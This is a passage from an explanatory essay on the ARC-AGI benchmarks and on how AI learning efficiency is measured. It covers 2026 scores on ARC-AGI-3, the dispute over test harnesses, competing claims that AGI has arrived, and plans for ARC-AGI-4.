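Knoop thought that raising accuracy on these puzzles was now mainly an engineering problem, but that closing the efficiency gap still required new scientific ideas. If efficiency means cost, the second claim soon looked doubtful. Within a week of his review, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which came within about a point of Poetiq's score at roughly a sixteenth of the cost. GPT-5.2 also cost less per puzzle than the people in ARC Prize's study, as *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out.

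### What efficiency can mean

Cost per puzzle is easy to compare, but it leaves out most of what a system learned beforehand. NVARC's $0.20 covered solving a puzzle, but not generating the artificial puzzles the team trained its model on. A person's $17 likewise excludes what they learned about objects and shapes in childhood. Because each puzzle has a new rule, the cost includes some learning, but only the last stage of it.

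If efficiency means using little training data, one of the most efficient systems is also one of the smallest. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) present CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. For each puzzle, it starts from random values and trains on that puzzle alone, without the answer. It is trained to find the shortest description of the grids. If a red shape always moves until it touches a blue one, stating that rule takes less information than listing the colour of every cell, and the same rule can produce the missing grid.

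CompressARC solved 20% of the original ARC evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each with one consumer graphics card. It starts each puzzle with less experience than any person has. But it is slow, solves far fewer puzzles than most people, and carries nothing over from one puzzle to the next. Liao and Gu also designed it to treat rotated, reflected and recoloured grids alike. These built-in assumptions are priors, even though they add no training data.

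*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. The model guesses an answer, then updates a set of internal notes and revises the guess, for up to 16 rounds. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than several commercial models, even though it has less than 0.01% of their parameters. It learned from puzzles rather than the enormous collections of text used to train language models.

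But a small model isn't necessarily good at generalizing. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) examined the model's predecessor, which had 27 million parameters. Most of its performance came from training on the examples in the puzzles it had to solve, and practice on other puzzles helped little. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the newer model's score came from its design and how much from extra computation or task-specific priors.

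CompressARC needs less data than o3 but solves far fewer puzzles. GPT-5.2 is cheaper than a person but was trained on far more text than a person reads. Which of them learns most efficiently depends on how much weight one gives to data, computing power and money. Knoop's 2024 argument was about computing power, ARC Prize's 2025 leaderboard measured efficiency in money, and Chollet's formula counts only information. Information is the hardest of the three to measure for commercial models, because their developers do not disclose all the training data.

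## Do the AI models of 2026 meet the definition?

The best models of late 2026 do at least as well as people on ARC-AGI-3, the test ARC Prize designed to compare how efficiently people and AI learn. That isn't enough to fully meet the definition, because the test consists only of short puzzle games, and its score counts a model's moves but not its training or running costs.

### Games without instructions

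ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The first two versions gave the solver worked examples. The third puts an AI agent into a simple turn-based game without telling it the rules or the goal. At each step the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of the moves it can make (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The agent has to try something, see what changes, and work out which patches of colour are objects, how they behave and what counts as winning. The games draw only on core knowledge, and each has several levels.

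To set a human baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games before the launch. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the players who completed it. ARC Prize compares the agent's moves with this baseline on every level and combines the results into a percentage. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level in no more moves than the baseline. If the baseline for a level is 30 moves, an agent that takes 60 loses some of the credit.

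The baseline excludes testers who didn't finish the level, so it is harder to match than it sounds. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

In his December 2025 review for ARC Prize, Knoop hoped that this kind of scoring would provide the first formal comparison of human and AI learning efficiency. Each move gives the player more experience of the game, so a player who needs few moves has learned from little experience. Counting moves also penalises the crudest kind of brute force, trying everything at random, because it uses up moves quickly.

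### From under 1% to 100%

The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Within eight months of the launch, one model had reached 100%.

The table shows scores on games that ARC Prize keeps hidden from the public. The last two columns are for different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness preserves only the notes the model writes, while the other also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next.

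| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

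The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. The scores with preserved reasoning match those on ARC Prize's leaderboard.

The models also began to play differently. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and solved five that no model had solved before. GPT-6 Astra developed its own shorthand. In one game it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record that its player was at those coordinates, carrying nothing and facing west. It wrote multi-step plans in the same shorthand. Astra also built small programs for each game when ARC Prize let it write and run code. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding a route, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols.

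Astra, running at maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they eventually won. It found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as a person once they understand how a game works.

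In December 2025, Knoop thought that closing the efficiency gap would take new scientific ideas. Astra closed it nine months later, on the measure he had chosen. Either OpenAI found such ideas very quickly or closing the gap required fewer of them than he thought.

Scores also rose sharply in the 2026 contest for ARC-AGI-2, the older puzzle test. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the hidden puzzles, and Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. The winning score a year earlier was 24%. The programs had to run offline, so they could not query commercial models. One model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

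These entries say less about the definition than the commercial models do, because their developers built them for a known type of puzzle.

### The dispute over the harness

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. OpenAI examined the recordings and found two causes. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and its brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

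OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it (compaction). On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the new score with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But Opus 5 earned its score on the hidden games, which seem to be harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on them and 13.3% on the public ones with the same harness. OpenAI showed that this harness had lowered its model's score, but not that its model was better than Anthropic's.

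Chollet accepted most of OpenAI's case. He told critics that a harness is unacceptable if its developers made it for the benchmark or put knowledge of the benchmark into it. He considers general settings that any customer can use fair, as long as testers report them and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both kinds of harness.

Chollet's distinction matters because a specialised harness can greatly raise a model's score. In July, Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public games with Claude models that had scored far lower in ARC Prize's harness. Their software has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. When a game scored below 80, they also had a second model replay it and kept the better result. A person playing for the first time has no method worked out in advance and no second player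 to replay the games that went badly.

The harness that preserves reasoning seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Someone who had to start each move from a page of notes would play worse too. The comparison still isn't exact, because a model's stored text is more reliable than human memory, and ARC Prize's human players had no notepad. ARC Prize nevertheless believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

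The harness also affects how much Astra's score varies with reasoning effort. With reasoning preserved, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six effort settings, including with reasoning effort turned off. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The highest of these is above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester, although that estimate is for the public games.

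### What a count of moves leaves out

If a person and a model both finish an unfamiliar level in 40 moves, they get the same score on ARC-AGI-3. But if the model had trained beforehand on thousands of similar games, it would score lower under Chollet's formula, because what it gained from them would count among its priors. The person may have played video games too, but not thousands written to resemble the test.

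Chollet foresaw this problem. According to a quotation in a forum discussion involving intenex and others, he said in February 2026 that he expected models to master ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year", and that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories directly targeted it. The games were new to Astra in the sense that ARC Prize had kept them hidden, but Astra may have trained on similar games. OpenAI does not disclose its training data.

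Running costs are easier to check. Astra's best run on the hidden games cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. The price of Astra's run would pay people to complete more than 1,000 games, many times the number in the test. ARC Prize points out that most of the fee pays for a player's time. At the price of electricity, the energy a player's brain uses during a game costs less than a tenth of a cent.

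Chollet's formula leaves out such costs, but Knoop's argument against brute force depends on them. A model can make few moves and still search wastefully if it considers a huge number of possible rules between moves. Astra also scored high with reasoning effort turned off, which is some evidence that wasteful search doesn't explain its results, although that run cost even more, at $23,457.

The September 2026 wording of the definition also requires that a system can learn *any* skill a human can. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are closed-ended, with fixed goals, and that the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. When someone manages a team or calms a frightened patient, the goals can change and the same action can have different effects. Walsh, one of the experts interviewed in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, said that ARC-AGI-3 covers "a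 very specific part of AGI" and that there may never be a single test for all of it.

### The claims that AGI has arrived

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might eventually see the model as the arrival of AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The same day, he announced on social media that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. That test is based on the definition of AGI as efficient skill acquisition, whereas OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms.

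Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and called the statement an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agreed with Huang but criticised him for never defining the term. It also accused Marcus of changing his criteria for AGI. He had helped develop the 2025 definition based on human mental abilities, but now pointed to ten tasks from a bet about AI. Forrester thought several of them described something closer to superintelligence.

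AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) agreed with Marcus that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition or a test. The society, a group of AGI researchers, compared Astra's results with the many tests proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. It found strong results on some and no direct evidence on others. It also warned against crediting one model with another's achievements. For example, OpenAI had just published a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

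Marcus's complaint does not apply to ARC Prize, which has published both a definition and a test. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that mastering the test would not prove a system was AGI.

### Does ARC-AGI-4 move the goalposts?

ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 and aims to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, the test will address what the organisers call the invention gap, the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. This is the foundation's position, not a statement by Knoop.

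When ARC Prize (2025) launched the second version of the test, it adopted Chollet's rule for recognising AGI. Under that rule, AGI has not arrived while anyone can still find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Once models solve one set of tasks, the rule therefore requires looking for another, even if a sceptic could say that ARC Prize will always find a reason to withhold the title.

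Whether ARC-AGI-4 follows the rule depends on the kind of invention it tests. The organisers described recent AI proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, as evidence that AI can work through open problems once somebody has formalised them. Hardly anyone can prove such things or invent the concepts that make a new field of mathematics possible. If ARC-AGI-4 requires inventions like that, a model could fail it and still be as capable as an ordinary person, and ARC Prize would have moved the goalposts. But people also invent on a small scale, such as when a parent makes up a game from whatever is in the room. A test of that ability would follow the rule if ordinary people can pass it.

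Under this rule, one suitable task is enough to show that AGI has not arrived, but failing to find one can never quite show that it has, because people may not have looked in the right place. Neither Chollet nor ARC Prize has said how long the search should last. Until ARC-AGI-4 appears, the series contains no test on which the average person clearly beats the best models.

### The two definitions on the same models

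In 2024 Knoop told Sequoia Capital that existing kinds of AI model might be close to meeting the economic definition, but he thought they were far from meeting his own. On the tests available in late 2026, AI models look closer to meeting his definition than the economic one.

On tests of practical work, AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra's scores as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reported early evidence that AI could not yet automate AI research. None of these results measures the share of paid work that AI can do, and a low score doesn't show that people would do better. Still, they fall far short of showing that a model outperforms people at most valuable work, let alone without supervision. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast,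 models have reached the human standard.

One reason for the difference may be how long the learning lasts. ARC Prize's players attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, so ARC-AGI-3 compares people and models on what they can learn in about ten minutes. A new employee builds up knowledge over months, remembering last week's mistakes and getting to know the customers. A model that outplays people in a ten-minute game may still be unable to do this, and the game would not show it.

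Which definition models are closer to meeting also depends on which of ARC Prize's wordings is used. If AGI only has to "match the learning efficiency of humans", as its website puts it, ARC-AGI-3 is direct evidence that models are close, at least on short tasks and if their training isn't counted. The September wording is much more demanding. It requires a system to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person does. Such a system could learn almost any job, so it would come close to meeting the economic definition too. Knoop once objected that the economic definition was too easy to meet, but a model that met his newest wording would have to be able to learn nearly all the same work, as well as every unpaid skill.
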